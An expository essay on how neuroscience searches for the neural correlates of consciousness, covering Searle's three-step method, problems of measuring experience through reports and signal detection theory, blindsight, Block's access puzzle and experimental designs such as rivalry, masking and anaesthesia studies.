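# How Science Looks for the Causes of Consciousness

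## The proposal: correlation, then cause, then theory

Consciousness is subjective experience. A creature is conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is for a person drinking coffee but not, as far as anyone can tell, for the cup. The evidence that brains produce consciousness is very strong. Injuries to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, often take away one kind of experience and leave the rest, and drugs that act on the brain change how things feel. Nobody yet knows which events in the brain produce consciousness, or how they do it.

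In *Consciousness* (2000), an article for neuroscientists, the philosopher John Searle proposed looking for the causes of consciousness in three steps: finding the brain events that go along with it, testing whether those events actually cause it, and building a theory, ideally a set of laws, of how they do. Searle thought this was the usual order of work in science. Applying it to consciousness was contentious, as most neuroscientists had until recently considered the subject outside their field.

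### What the word covers

One common reason for not studying consciousness was that nobody seemed able to define it. Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, answered by distinguishing two kinds of definition. An analytic definition states what something fundamentally is, such as that water is H2O. A common-sense definition only identifies what people are talking about, such as the clear, tasteless liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes. Chemists needed something like the common-sense definition to know which liquid to study, and their work then produced the analytic one. Searle's common-sense definition of consciousness is the awareness that begins when we wake from a dreamless sleep and continues until we fall asleep again, go into a coma or die, and it also includes dreams.

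The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, had been warier still. They advised against any precise definition for the time being, arguing that everyone has a rough idea of what the word means and that a premature definition would probably mislead. In practice this is not far from Searle's position. Even a rough definition distinguishes consciousness from attention, since I can feel the shirt on my back without attending to it, and from self-consciousness, since a pain can hurt without the sufferer thinking about being a self. It also excludes intelligent behaviour, which some writers have used the word to mean. But the definition starts from human waking life and can't settle unfamiliar cases. Searle thought it pointless to worry about snails until science had an account of the familiar kind of consciousness.

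Here, a conscious state means being conscious at all, as opposed to being in dreamless sleep, deep anaesthesia or coma. Conscious content is what a conscious subject experiences at a given moment, such as a face, a toothache or a tune. A dreamer is in a conscious state even though the content of the dream has little to do with their surroundings. In their review of the field, *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) make the same distinction between the "level" and the "contents" of consciousness, and note that researchers still disagree about whether the two can be completely separated.

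Searle's first step is to look for the brain events called the neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC. *Neural correlates of consciousness* (Koch et al., 2016) gives the standard definition of the NCC as the minimum neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a specific conscious experience. The paper also distinguishes the content-specific NCC, which supports one content (such as a face, whether the subject sees, dreams or imagines it), from the full NCC, which supports experience in general.

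An older objection to the whole enterprise is that science is objective and experience is subjective, so a science of experience is impossible. Searle replies that "subjective" has two meanings. The claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is subjective because it is a matter of opinion. An ache in someone's lower back is subjective because it exists only while somebody feels it, but whether that person has the ache is not a matter of opinion. I think this answers the objection in principle. The practical question is how anyone else can establish that the person has the ache, and every experiment in this field has to begin by answering a question of this kind somehow.

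### Semmelweis and the three steps

Searle took his model from medicine. As he tells the story, Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, found that women who gave birth in hospital died of puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth, more often than women who stayed at home. The rate was exceptionally high among women examined by medical students who had come straight from the autopsy room without washing their hands. This was a correlation. Semmelweis then tested for a cause by changing one thing and watching whether the other changed with it. He made the students wash in chlorinated lime, and mortality dropped steeply. Germ theory came later and explained why the washing worked.

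Scientists can find a cause, and even act on it, with little idea of how it works. Semmelweis could tell that something about unwashed hands mattered without knowing what was on them. The correlation alone would not have shown him this, because it also fitted other explanations, such as rougher examinations by inexperienced students.

*The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, a survey by the philosopher Hohwy (2007), illustrates the general point with the weather. A falling barometer reading and falling air pressure both precede a storm. Moving the barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather, but changing the air pressure does. Until someone intervenes, the needle and the pressure look like equally good candidates for the storm's cause.

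In 2000 Searle placed consciousness research in "the early Semmelweis phase", meaning it was still at the first step. As an example, he used Crick's tentative suggestion that the NCC consists of neurons firing in synchrony about forty times a second in circuits between the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and two layers of the cortex. If that had turned out to be the correlate, the next step would have been to manipulate the firing and see what happened to consciousness. But researchers had not identified the NCC with any of their scanning methods. Scans of people in dreaming sleep did look different from scans of people in slow-wave sleep, a deep stage, but the brains in those two states differ in many other ways, and nobody could say which differences had to do with consciousness.

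If anything, the comparison makes the field look more advanced than it was at the time. Semmelweis had found his correlation before he tried chlorinated lime, while neuroscientists were still looking for theirs. Cleeremans and colleagues list the forty-per-second idea among the once popular hypotheses that the evidence has since ruled out, at least in the form that ties consciousness uniquely to that rhythm.

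The analogy may also fail at the last stage, theory. Germ theory explained why dirty hands lead to fever, but some philosophers doubt that any list of brain causes could explain in the same way why experience exists.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only in the background

For the second step Searle asked for two tests. A candidate cause is necessary if consciousness never occurs without it, so the experimenter removes it and sees whether the subject loses consciousness. It is sufficient if its presence guarantees consciousness, so the experimenter produces it in an unconscious subject and sees whether consciousness returns. A cause can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the brain had two separate circuits, either of which could produce the same experience. Switching one off would change nothing as long as the other was working, so an experimenter who only removed things would wrongly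 rule out both circuits.

The standard definition of the NCC requires only that the set of events be sufficient for the experience and minimal. Minimality matters because the state of a person's whole brain is presumably sufficient for whatever the person is experiencing, but we learn nothing from knowing this. Researchers therefore try, as Hohwy puts it, to whittle the set down.

He illustrates how hard the whittling is with a patch of cortex called the fusiform face area. Its activity goes up when people see faces, so it is an obvious candidate for the NCC of seeing a face. But some patients with damage to the right parietal lobe, further up and back in the brain, are not aware of things on their left, and their face area can respond to a face there that they do not report seeing. So activity in this area cannot be enough by itself for seeing a face, unless the patients do see the face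 and cannot report it.

Sufficiency also depends on background conditions. Searle's are that the subject is alive, is at a suitable temperature and has a brain working at a certain level of activity. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...*, give blood flow and oxygen supply as examples. Consciousness depends on them, but they don't determine what the subject is conscious of.

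The removal test, which checks whether consciousness disappears when something is taken away, is weaker than it looks. Stopping blood flow to the brain ends consciousness, but no one concludes that blood flow is the cause they were looking for. Crick and Koch raised the same objection to a traditional candidate, the reticular activating system, a set of brainstem structures that keeps the cortex awake. They wrote that locating consciousness there is a little like thinking that the characteristic part of a television set is its power supply.

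For conscious content, we can tell the two kinds of condition apart fairly well by asking whether varying a factor changes which experience the subject has, or only whether the subject has any. This question doesn't help with the conscious state, because whether there is any experience is what needs explaining. According to Cleeremans and colleagues, researchers still disagree over whether the brainstem's arousal systems merely enable consciousness or are part of its material basis, and I suspect this difficulty is part of the reason.

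### Causing an experience and constituting it

Talk of causes suggests one event followed by another, as when a shot causes a death. This picture is awkward when applied to the brain, because an experience that follows a brain event as a separate event begins to look like something over and above the brain, which is dualism. The alternative is constitution, where the experience consists in the brain event rather than being caused by it. Hohwy reports that most researchers think of it this way.

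Searle held that a cause need not come before its effect or be a separate thing from it. A table is solid because its molecules vibrate in a lattice. The solidity exists at the same time as the vibration and is not a second object beside the molecules, yet Searle thought it proper to say that the molecules cause it. He held that brain processes cause consciousness in the same way, and that consciousness is a state of the brain.

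Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Both sides deny any extra substance and expect that interfering with the right brain events will change the experience, so the second step can go ahead on either reading. But causing an experience does differ from constituting it. An ordinary cause can come before its effect, and can occur without it if a later stage in the process fails, while an event that constitutes an experience can do neither. Signals in the optic nerve help cause the sight of a face, but they come before it and can occur without it, so they are poor candidates for what the sight consists in.

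A separate question is whether brain events cause consciousness through their physical properties or through the computation they carry out. If the cause is physical, such as the chemistry of the brain's cells or the currents in its tissue, a machine without the same causal powers would have no experience, however well it imitated a brain. If the cause is computational, any system that did the same information processing would be conscious, whatever it was made of. Searle firmly held that the cause is physical, though he allowed that other materials might one day duplicate what brains do.

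### One experience at a time, or the whole field

The first step requires deciding which correlate to look for. Searle observed that most researchers take what he called the building-block approach. They assume that a person's conscious field, everything they experience at one moment, consists of parts, such as the red of a curtain, the taste of coffee and the wind from the window. They expect that finding out what makes one part conscious will help explain the others. Crick and Koch reasoned this way in 1990, tentatively assuming that one mechanism, or a few, underlies every form of consciousness. They started with vision because a lot was already known about it and it works in much the same way in humans and other primates. The neuroscientists Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki took the idea furthest, proposing that each stage of processing in the brain has its own small consciousness and that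 the brain joins these together afterwards.

Searle doubted such experiments because all the subjects are already awake. In binocular rivalry, for example, the experimenter shows each eye a different picture, and the person sees first one and then the other, though the pictures stay the same. The brain activity that changes along with the experience is a candidate for the NCC of that content. But the person is conscious throughout, so the experiment compares two contents rather than consciousness with its absence. Patients with blindsight are also wide awake when they are tested. They have damage to the first visual area of the cortex and can guess correctly whether a screen shows an X or an O while insisting that they see nothing.

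Searle preferred the unified-field approach, in which the question is how the brain produces a conscious field at all. In this approach, sights and sounds are changes in a field that already exists. He asked readers to imagine waking from dreamless sleep in a completely dark room. You perceive almost nothing, yet you are conscious, and a moment ago you were not. He thought the correlate researchers should look for was whatever changed in your brain when you woke. He guessed that they would find it in the activity of large masses of neurons in the thalamus and cortex.

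Searle insisted that experiment would have to decide between the approaches, and he described a case in which their predictions differ. If the building-block approach is right, triggering the NCC for red in a totally unconscious patient with an otherwise healthy brain should make the patient experience red and nothing else. Searle did not believe that this could happen. The prediction is clear but hard to test, since a patient who experienced only red could hardly report it at the time.

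Hohwy objects that Searle has made content irrelevant, and so must accept a conscious field with nothing in it, which hardly seems conscious. I don't think Searle's dark room commits him to that, since the person lying there still feels the bed and the covers. Hohwy's positive suggestion, that consciousness might be one property that needs both a trigger and enabling conditions, seems better to me. Similarly, a sugar cube dissolves only if someone puts it in water and the water is in a normal condition, but we don't conclude from this that sugar has two kinds of solubility. If consciousness works this way, researchers can study either the trigger or the enabling conditions while holding the other fixed.

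Much of the field has settled on roughly this compromise. Boly and colleagues propose looking for the full NCC by comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep, and also approaching it by sampling the correlates of many different contents. The sampling works only if the correlates of separate contents add up to the correlate of consciousness, which Searle questioned. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) raise the same worry in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, where they argue that the search for NCCs as such presupposes a "Lite-Brite" model of consciousness, named after a toy in which children make pictures out of separate glowing pegs.

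### From the call of 1990 to the testing of theories

Cleeremans and colleagues trace the proposal to treat consciousness as a biological problem back to a 1902 article in *Science* by Minot, which reads almost as if it were new. But few took up the proposal for much of the twentieth century, partly, Crick and Koch thought, because of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study only behaviour. In 1990, Crick and Koch wrote that the time was ripe to study the neural basis of consciousness. They set aside the harder philosophical questions and asked how the neural activity that goes with consciousness differs from the activity that does not.

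The proposal was well timed. Scientific American's *Why consciousness is the hardest problem in science* dates functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to the same year. Studies of correlates multiplied, most of them on vision. In 1998, Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural pattern underlying consciousness within twenty-five years. Koch lost, and gave Chalmers the wine in June 2023.

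Cleeremans and colleagues, writing in October 2025, describe a gradual change from collecting differences between seen and unseen stimuli to testing predictions derived from particular theories. A recent survey cited in their paper counted more than two hundred theoretical approaches. The change is far from complete. In a database of experiments bearing on the leading theories, only 35 per cent had been designed in advance to test a theory's predictions.

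Researchers have therefore started on Searle's third step before finishing the first, and I don't think that is necessarily a mistake. Hohwy compared searching for correlates without a theory to a fishing expedition. It produces a long, unsystematic list of active brain areas, which gives an experimenter no particular reason to interfere with one rather than another. He expected the discovery of the NCC to be slow and to proceed together with the development of theories.

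## Measuring whether a person is conscious of something

To correlate brain events with experience, a researcher needs to record both what the subject's brain is doing and what the subject is experiencing at the time. Scanners and electrodes can record brain activity, but no instrument can do the same for experience. In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1998) imagined a consciousness meter that would make the work easy. A researcher would wave it at the subject, read off the experience and note which brain processes went with it. Chalmers thought such a meter could not be built, even in principle.

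Chalmers argued that researchers rely instead on "preexperimental bridging principles", which are rules for judging from the outside whether someone is conscious, and of what. Researchers adopt these rules before an experiment rather than deriving them from its results. By far the most common is that people who say they see red are experiencing red. Nobody reports everything they experience, so in practice the rule covers whatever a person could report. Work on animals needs a broader rule, which Chalmers states as the principle that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour. When Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues studied binocular rivalry in monkeys, the monkeys pressed bars to indicate what they saw. If a monkey could press a bar in response to a red light but do nothing else with the information, we would suspect an unconscious reflex.

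A claim about the NCC then rests on an argument with three lines:

1. Consciousness goes with availability for report and control (bridging principle).
2. Availability goes with brain process N (experimental finding).
3. So consciousness goes with brain process N.

The experiment supports only the second line. Chalmers pointed out that any neural correlate of consciousness found this way will be a mechanism of availability, because the researchers were tracking availability. Such experiments will therefore tend to support a theory that equates consciousness with availability, whether or not the theory is true.

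Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, tried to list all the assumptions researchers make when they trust a subject's report. The two most important are that reports vary with the experience they are about, at least during the experiment, and that the subject has no experiences during the experiment that they would be unable to report. Gamez does not claim to prove either assumption. He proposes treating the field's findings as true given the assumptions, so a finding can't later serve as evidence for them.

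### What each measure assumes

Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* describes a typical experiment. A shape flashes on a screen, quickly followed by a mask, a second pattern that makes the shape hard to see. The subject presses one button to say whether the shape was a square or a diamond and another to say "seen" or "guessed", and does this about two thousand times. Only the second answer is about the subject's own mind. Measures of consciousness differ in which of these answers they use and in what the subject has to report in the second.

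Subjects giving a plain yes/no report probably don't draw the line between "seen" and "unseen" where experience stops. People who are unsure whether they saw something tend to say that they didn't, so the measure is likely to count faint experiences as none. Individual answers can also be unreliable, since a bored subject may press any button, or say "seen" because the last five answers were "unseen". Michel notes that researchers therefore usually interpret patterns over many trials and don't try to say whether the subject was conscious of the stimulus on any particular one. This is a problem for experimenters who want to sort brain recordings into seen and unseen trials.

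Graded scales let subjects report experiences between seeing nothing and seeing clearly. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, for example, has four steps, from no experience through a brief glimpse to a clear experience. In a study by Ward and colleagues, subjects looked at briefly flashed coloured letters and could report no sense of colour, a vague sense, a clear sense without the colours of individual letters, or a clear sense of each letter's colour. Most chose one of the two middle options, which a yes/no question would have hidden. But researchers who use a scale must assume that its steps mean the same thing to every subject. Michel (2018), in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, argues that nobody has established what the Perceptual Awareness Scale measures, so the reports are ambiguous. A middle rating might mean a dim view of the whole shape or a sharp view of one corner.

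To collect confidence ratings, researchers avoid the word "see" and ask subjects how sure they are that their answer about the screen was right. This assumes that people can judge how good their information is only if the information is conscious. If subjects do better than chance on the trials they call pure guesses, this counts as a sign of unconscious perception (the guessing criterion). If their confidence rises and falls with their accuracy, this counts as a sign of consciousness (the zero-correlation criterion, named after the opposite case, in which the two are unrelated). Both criteria can mislead, because confidence is a judgement about an answer and not about an experience. Someone may see two lines perfectly well and have no idea which is longer. Information can also fade between the answer and the confidence rating, so that confidence tracks accuracy badly even though the subject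 saw the stimulus.

Some experimenters ask people to bet on their answers instead, on the theory that money motivates them to use everything they know. Navindra Persaud and colleagues tried this with GY, a blindsight patient. He detected stimuli correctly 70 per cent of the time but placed the best bet only 48 per cent of the time, which they took as evidence that he was unaware of what guided his answers. The philosopher Ian Phillips collects the objections in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. People who dislike losing money bet low when they are unsure, whatever they have seen. The payoffs in this experiment also made it best to bet high every time, so a perfect bettor's choices would not have shown whether he was aware of the stimuli.

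Forced-choice accuracy drops the second answer. The subject must choose between square and diamond, or say which of two intervals contained the flash, even if it feels like guessing, so the subject's caution has little effect on the result. But using this measure assumes that anyone who can tell two stimuli apart is conscious of the difference. Many researchers reject that assumption, which rules out unconscious perception almost by definition. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* makes the related complaint that many of the procedures in use too rarely classify perception as unconscious.

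### Seeing less, or saying less

Signal detection theory makes the problem with "seen" reports precise. Psychologists use it to separate what people can tell apart from how willing they are to say so. The theory assumes that every trial, even one with a blank screen, produces some activity in the subject's visual system, and that the amount varies from trial to trial. Plotted over many trials, the amounts form one bell curve for blank screens and another, further to the right, for screens with a stimulus. In the simplest version, both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of activity above which the subject says "seen".

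Suppose a subject looks for a faint line in two sessions, and that half of the trials in each contain no line. A hit is saying "seen" when the line is there, and a false alarm is saying "seen" when it isn't. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and the formulas are

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where c is the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks.

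| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 50% | 4.6% | 0 | −1.68 | 1.68 | 0.84 |

In the second session the subject reports the line on only half of the trials that contain it, down from 80 per cent, but sensitivity, or how well the subject can tell line from blank, is the same. The overall share of correct answers is therefore a misleading measure of sensitivity, because it falls from 80 to about 73 per cent. If the experimenter used forced choice instead, asking which of two intervals contained the line, the theory would predict 88 per cent correct in both sessions (the proportion of the bell curve below d′/√2, or 1.19).

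We can't tell from the numbers in the table whether the subject's experience changed, because two different explanations fit them equally well. The line may have looked the same throughout while the subject became stricter about reporting that they saw it, perhaps because the experimenter had started to penalize false alarms. Or the subject may have stopped experiencing the line at all on some trials in the second session.

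Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, argue for taking the second possibility seriously. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet people don't have faint elephant experiences all day. So there may be a perceptual criterion, a level that neural activity must reach before it produces any experience, as well as the response criterion that governs what people say. Phillips doubts that the extra criterion is needed and prefers an explanation with one kind of criterion if it covers the facts.

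The cause of a criterion shift offers some evidence about what changed. A shift that follows a change in payoffs is probably a change in what people say. Michel and Lau cite an experiment in which Jin and Glickfeld used light to control neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. This moved the animals' criterion in either direction with little effect on sensitivity. The manipulation varied unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have changed their strategy. This is good evidence that a criterion shift can start in the sensory system, but it doesn't settle whether anything looked different to the mice.

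### Blindsight

The most famous case of performance without acknowledged experience is DB, the first blindsight patient the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied. DB had damage to the primary visual cortex on the right side of his brain and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked him in the early 1970s to guess about things they showed him there, he could tell X's from O's and distinguish lines at different angles. Weiskrantz called this blindsight and concluded that we can't tell from how well people perform whether they are aware of what they are responding to.

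That conclusion has become textbook knowledge, and it would refute any bridging principle that infers consciousness straight from skilled choice. Chalmers tried to defend his own principle by stressing the word "directly", since a blindsight patient can use the information only indirectly. DB's case is difficult to build on because metal clips in his brain prevented researchers from mapping the damage carefully. A common criticism of blindsight studies is that surviving islands of visual cortex may explain what patients can do.

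Much of the later evidence comes from GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He said that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In some experiments he could tell almost without error which way a stimulus was moving.

Phillips argues that patients like GY do see in the blind field, though very poorly and in an unfamiliar way, and that a strict criterion keeps them from saying so. Campion, Latto and Smith suggested something similar in 1983, and Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) examined the same possibility in a patient known as GR. Azzopardi and Cowey did measure a strict criterion in GY, about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was present, compared with about 0 in forced choice. An observer with the sensitivity of the worked example and a criterion of 2 would look much like a blindsight patient, saying "seen"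 on only about 12 per cent of the trials with a stimulus but getting 88 per cent right in forced choice.

GY's reports also depend on what he is asked to report. When Stoerig and Barth told him to press a button whenever he saw something, he almost never pressed it for stimuli in his blind field. When they told him to press it whenever he was aware of something, he pressed it for stimuli across large parts of that field. In an experiment by Kentridge and colleagues, he reported awareness on more than 60 per cent of trials at two locations and said he was "seeing a lot".

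Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast ones with high contrast. But knowing that something appeared is different from knowing what it was. A patient might learn to notice the effects of a stimulus on their own eye movements, which would explain why they press "aware" but not how they tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. Michel and Lau cite a patient who reported awareness more than half the time while performing at chance on four of five tasks.

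Their best evidence comes from a later study of GY by Persaud and colleagues, who showed him weaker stimuli on his good side so that he performed equally well on both. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so general caution does not explain the difference. However, his bets there were less closely related to whether his answers were right.

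Phillips replies that equal performance does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can recognise a stop light by its position, and so does as well as anyone else while seeing something different. Phillips also finds equal performance with different experience in people with undamaged brains. In Lau and Passingham's experiment, subjects identified a shape equally well at two delays between the shape and its mask, but reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Jannati and Di Lollo showed that at the shorter delay the shape and mask fuse into a single object. Subjects can work out the shape from the blend but are reluctant to say that they saw it.

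For moving stimuli, GY's yes/no sensitivity matches his forced-choice sensitivity in the way the theory predicts, but for stationary stimuli it is too low. The two sides also disagree about why, and both explanations are partly guesswork. Phillips thinks GY's criterion drifts from trial to trial when the stimulus is stationary, which would make his measured sensitivity lower than his real sensitivity. Michel and Lau think the drift may itself be a symptom of missing experience, because a person who sees nothing has nothing to base a steady criterion on.

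Phillips has shown at least that blindsight is weak support for any theory that requires vision without any experience. His own view, that patients like GY do have visual experience, is harder to accept for stationary, low-contrast stimuli. With these stimuli, GY could make fine distinctions but almost never reported being aware of anything. He could have had visual experience detailed enough to guide those choices and denied it for decades, but the main reason to believe this is that it makes the theory simpler.

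### Block's puzzle

Blindsight raises the possibility that people can respond to something without experiencing it. The philosopher Ned Block has argued that the reverse may also be possible, and that people may experience things they cannot report. *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (Phillips, 2018) describes a problem Block identified in testing for this. Researchers must start with clear cases of conscious and unconscious perception, which they identify by what people say and deliberately do. But this is equally good evidence of cognitive access, meaning that the information is directly available to the person for reporting, reasoning and acting. In every clear case, the person therefore has both experience and access, or neither, so it is hard to see how such evidence could ever show one without the other.

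Block and others have used experiments that George Sperling published in 1960 to study whether people are conscious of more than they can report. Sperling flashed twelve letters in three rows, and his subjects could name only about four of them, though many said they had seen them all. If a tone just after the flash told them which row to report, they could name most of that row, whichever it was. So information about nearly all the letters must have survived until the tone. Block concludes that people experience the whole display but can report only part of it.

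Later experiments by Victor Lamme's group in Amsterdam extended the result. In one, subjects saw a set of tilted rectangles for a quarter of a second. One second after the rectangles disappeared, a cue marked where one of them had been. A new display then appeared, and subjects judged whether the rectangle in that place had the same tilt. The researchers estimated that people held about ten rectangles in this short-lived store, compared with just under six when the cue came after the new display. Subjects judged their own accuracy about equally well in both conditions, which the researchers took as a sign that the extra information was conscious.

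In reply, Phillips accepts everything these experiments show about information but denies that all of it was conscious. Perhaps the brain stores ten rectangles unconsciously and the cue brings one into experience. The confidence result doesn't rule this out, because subjects gave ratings only for the rectangle the cue had already picked out.

Evidence against Block's view can be reinterpreted in the same way. Claire Sergent and colleagues found that a cue up to 400 milliseconds after a faint stimulus made people less likely to say they had seen nothing, and concluded that the cue had made the stimulus conscious after the fact. A defender of Block can say that the stimulus was conscious all along and that the cue kept people from forgetting it. Block bet in 2012 that researchers would settle the question within ten years. In 2018, Phillips found no consensus and thought the puzzle was as hard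 as ever.

Gamez assumes that people can report all the experience they have during an experiment, but this presupposes an answer to the question of whether some experience cannot be reported. No-report paradigms, which infer experience from signs such as eye movements, do not settle the question either, because researchers first have to use reports to learn what the signs mean.

### The comparison with thermometers

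Other sciences have started without a trustworthy instrument. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang has described how this happened with temperature, and Michel applies his account to consciousness. The first people to build thermoscopes, forerunners of the thermometer that had no numbered scale, could check them only against their own sensations of hot and cold, which they knew were unreliable. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. The water can't be both, so sensation must be wrong in such cases. But sensation was good enough to tell boiling water from ice. If a thermoscope agreed with sensation in the easy cases and gave consistent readings in the hard ones, investigators had reason to trust it more than sensation. They could then use better instruments to correct their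 ideas about heat, and use the corrected ideas to build better instruments.

Michel thinks that measures of consciousness can improve in the same way. He starts from two rough principles, that people are more likely to be conscious of something the better they see it, and that they can usually tell whether they are conscious of it. If the task is to press a button whenever a large picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds, accuracy is obviously a good guide to consciousness. If a measure of confidence or visibility agrees with accuracy in such cases, there is some reason to trust it too. If it also gives the more plausible answer where accuracy seems to mislead, as with blindsight, it is the better measure. Michel does not claim that anyone has finished this work.

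The comparison with the thermoscope does hold against one kind of sceptic. Elizabeth Irvine has argued that choosing between introspective measures is arbitrary because researchers have no independent, accurate method to check them against. But the thermoscope shows that an inaccurate method can be enough to start with. Researchers can also make progress on particular errors. For example, they already have ways to reduce the effect of a strict criterion on confidence measures.

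The comparison with measuring temperature holds less well in disputed cases. With the lukewarm water, sensation contradicted itself, so anyone could see the error without a thermoscope. In blindsight, the patient's accuracy suggests consciousness of the stimulus and the patient's report suggests the opposite, but neither measure contradicts itself. Michel sides with the report because people can usually tell what they are conscious of. Phillips thinks GY's strict criterion prevents this. Neither can appeal to a rule like the one that water has only one temperature at a time.

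Two other differences make the problem worse. Several people can put their hands in the same bucket and compare what they feel, while only GY can compare his blind field with his good one. Physicists also ended up with a theory of heat that most of them accepted, and they could use it to work out which thermometers to correct and by how much. Consciousness researchers with different theories disagree about which measures to trust. Someone who equates consciousness with access will count the unreported letters in Sperling's display as unconscious, and Block will count them as conscious. Each side could spend years using its theory to refine its measures, and its measures to refine its theory, and end up further from the other side. Mckilliam likewise argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that such step-by-step refinement faces serious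 challenges when applied to consciousness.

Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, proposes treating consciousness as a natural kind, as chemists treat gold. Gold's properties occur together for an underlying reason, so a chemist can identify an unusual sample even if it lacks the familiar colour. Similarly, researchers would gather the behavioural and neural signs that occur together when people are clearly conscious, look for whatever explains why they do, and check whether it is present in a disputed case. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) recommends a similar method for catching mistaken reports, arguing that Michel's account of calibration is not enough by itself.

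This is probably the best available plan, but it needs the clear cases to share a single underlying kind. Since they all involve access as well as experience, researchers could end up finding access instead. Phillips is sceptical of the approach. Chalmers seems to have been similarly torn, as he wrote that experiments cannot refine the bridging principles and, a few pages later, that the principles may change as research proceeds. The measures agree well enough when a stimulus is large and lasts for seconds. But many experiments on the NCC deliberately use barely visible stimuli, for which the display differs least between "seen" and "unseen" trials and the choice of measure matters most.

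## Finding the brain activity that goes with experience

Once researchers can judge what a subject experiences, even imperfectly, they can compare brain activity with and without a given experience. Most use the contrastive method, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in the 1980s. The experimenter arranges two conditions that are as alike as possible, except that the subject is conscious of something in only one, then records brain activity in both and subtracts one recording from the other. Any activity left over is a candidate for the NCC. Making the conditions alike is hard, and most disputes about the results concern some other difference that the experimenter failed to remove.

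### Keeping the picture and changing the experience

To study conscious content, experimenters usually try to hold the stimulus constant while the experience changes. Binocular rivalry works well for this. Experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, and the subject presses a button whenever the experience switches between them. A neuron that fires more whenever the subject sees the face must be following the experience, since the light entering the eyes has not changed. Logothetis and his colleagues recorded from single neurons in monkeys and found that only about a fifth of those in the earliest visual areas of the cortex followed what the monkeys indicated they saw. About nine in ten did in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision that responds to whole objects. This suggested that the correlate of seeing an object lies nearer the end of the visual system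 than the beginning.

A preprint from October 2026 complicates this picture. Starr (2026) reported it for ScienceAlert in *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality*, and *Απίστευτο*, a Greek news article from To Thema Online, describes the design. Researchers at Berkeley and Princeton showed a face to one eye and then, without removing it, suddenly showed a different face to the other eye. Normally the viewer then stops seeing the first face and sees only the new one. But the activity of face-selective neurons in the monkeys alternated between the two faces around 15 times a second. If this survives peer review, and if the viewer really does see one steady face throughout, knowing which neurons to record from won't be enough to tell which face is seen, because the same neurons would represent the seen face at one moment and the unseen face a fraction of a second later.

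Masking lets the experimenter decide in advance which stimuli the subject will see. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues (2001) flashed words for 29 milliseconds. Subjects could read a word when blank screens came before and after it, but when patterns replaced the blanks, they saw only the patterns. Brain scans showed that even the unseen words activated areas in the left hemisphere involved in reading. The words subjects could read activated those areas much more strongly, and activity also spread to the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Some of this difference may come from the patterns, because the screens before and after the words differed between the two conditions.

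Threshold detection removes that problem. The experimenter finds a stimulus so faint that the subject reports it on only some trials, shows it hundreds of times, and sorts the recordings by what the subject said. The screen is identical on every trial. The brain's response to the screen is not, though, and signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the difference can be. Take the first session of the worked example above, in which d′ was 1.68 and the subject reported 80 per cent of the lines. If blank screens produce an average activity of 0 in this subject's visual system, screens with a line produce an average of 1.68. Splitting the line trials at the criterion gives two very different averages:

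"seen" trials: 1.68 + 0.28/0.80 = 2.03

"unseen" trials: 1.68 − 0.28/0.20 = 0.28

(The 0.28 in both sums is the height of the standard bell curve at the criterion. The shares of hits and misses are 0.80 and 0.20.) On the trials the subject missed, the line barely registered. The experimenter meant to compare a line the subject consciously saw with one processed unconsciously, but mostly compared a strong signal with almost no signal. Every brain process that responds to signal strength will appear in the result, whether or not it has anything to do with experience.

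### Awake, asleep and anaesthetised

The obvious way to study conscious states is to compare a waking brain with one in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. But these brains differ in far more than consciousness, and Searle objected to comparing two stages of sleep for the same reason. An anaesthetic depresses activity across most of the cortex and slows breathing and heart rate. A patient who has stopped responding may also still have experiences.

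Scheinin and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems in a scanning study of healthy men. They gave the men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, woke them while the drug was still flowing at a constant rate, and asked what they had experienced. Because the dose stayed the same, a difference between the scans before and after waking was not simply due to a change in dose. With both drugs, activity in the thalamus and a few areas of cortex along the midline and in the parietal lobe changed with responsiveness, and the researchers found much the same in natural sleep. But most of the men said they had had experiences, such as dreams, while they were unresponsive. So the contrast mainly separates people who are aware of their surroundings from people who are not, and both groups may be conscious.

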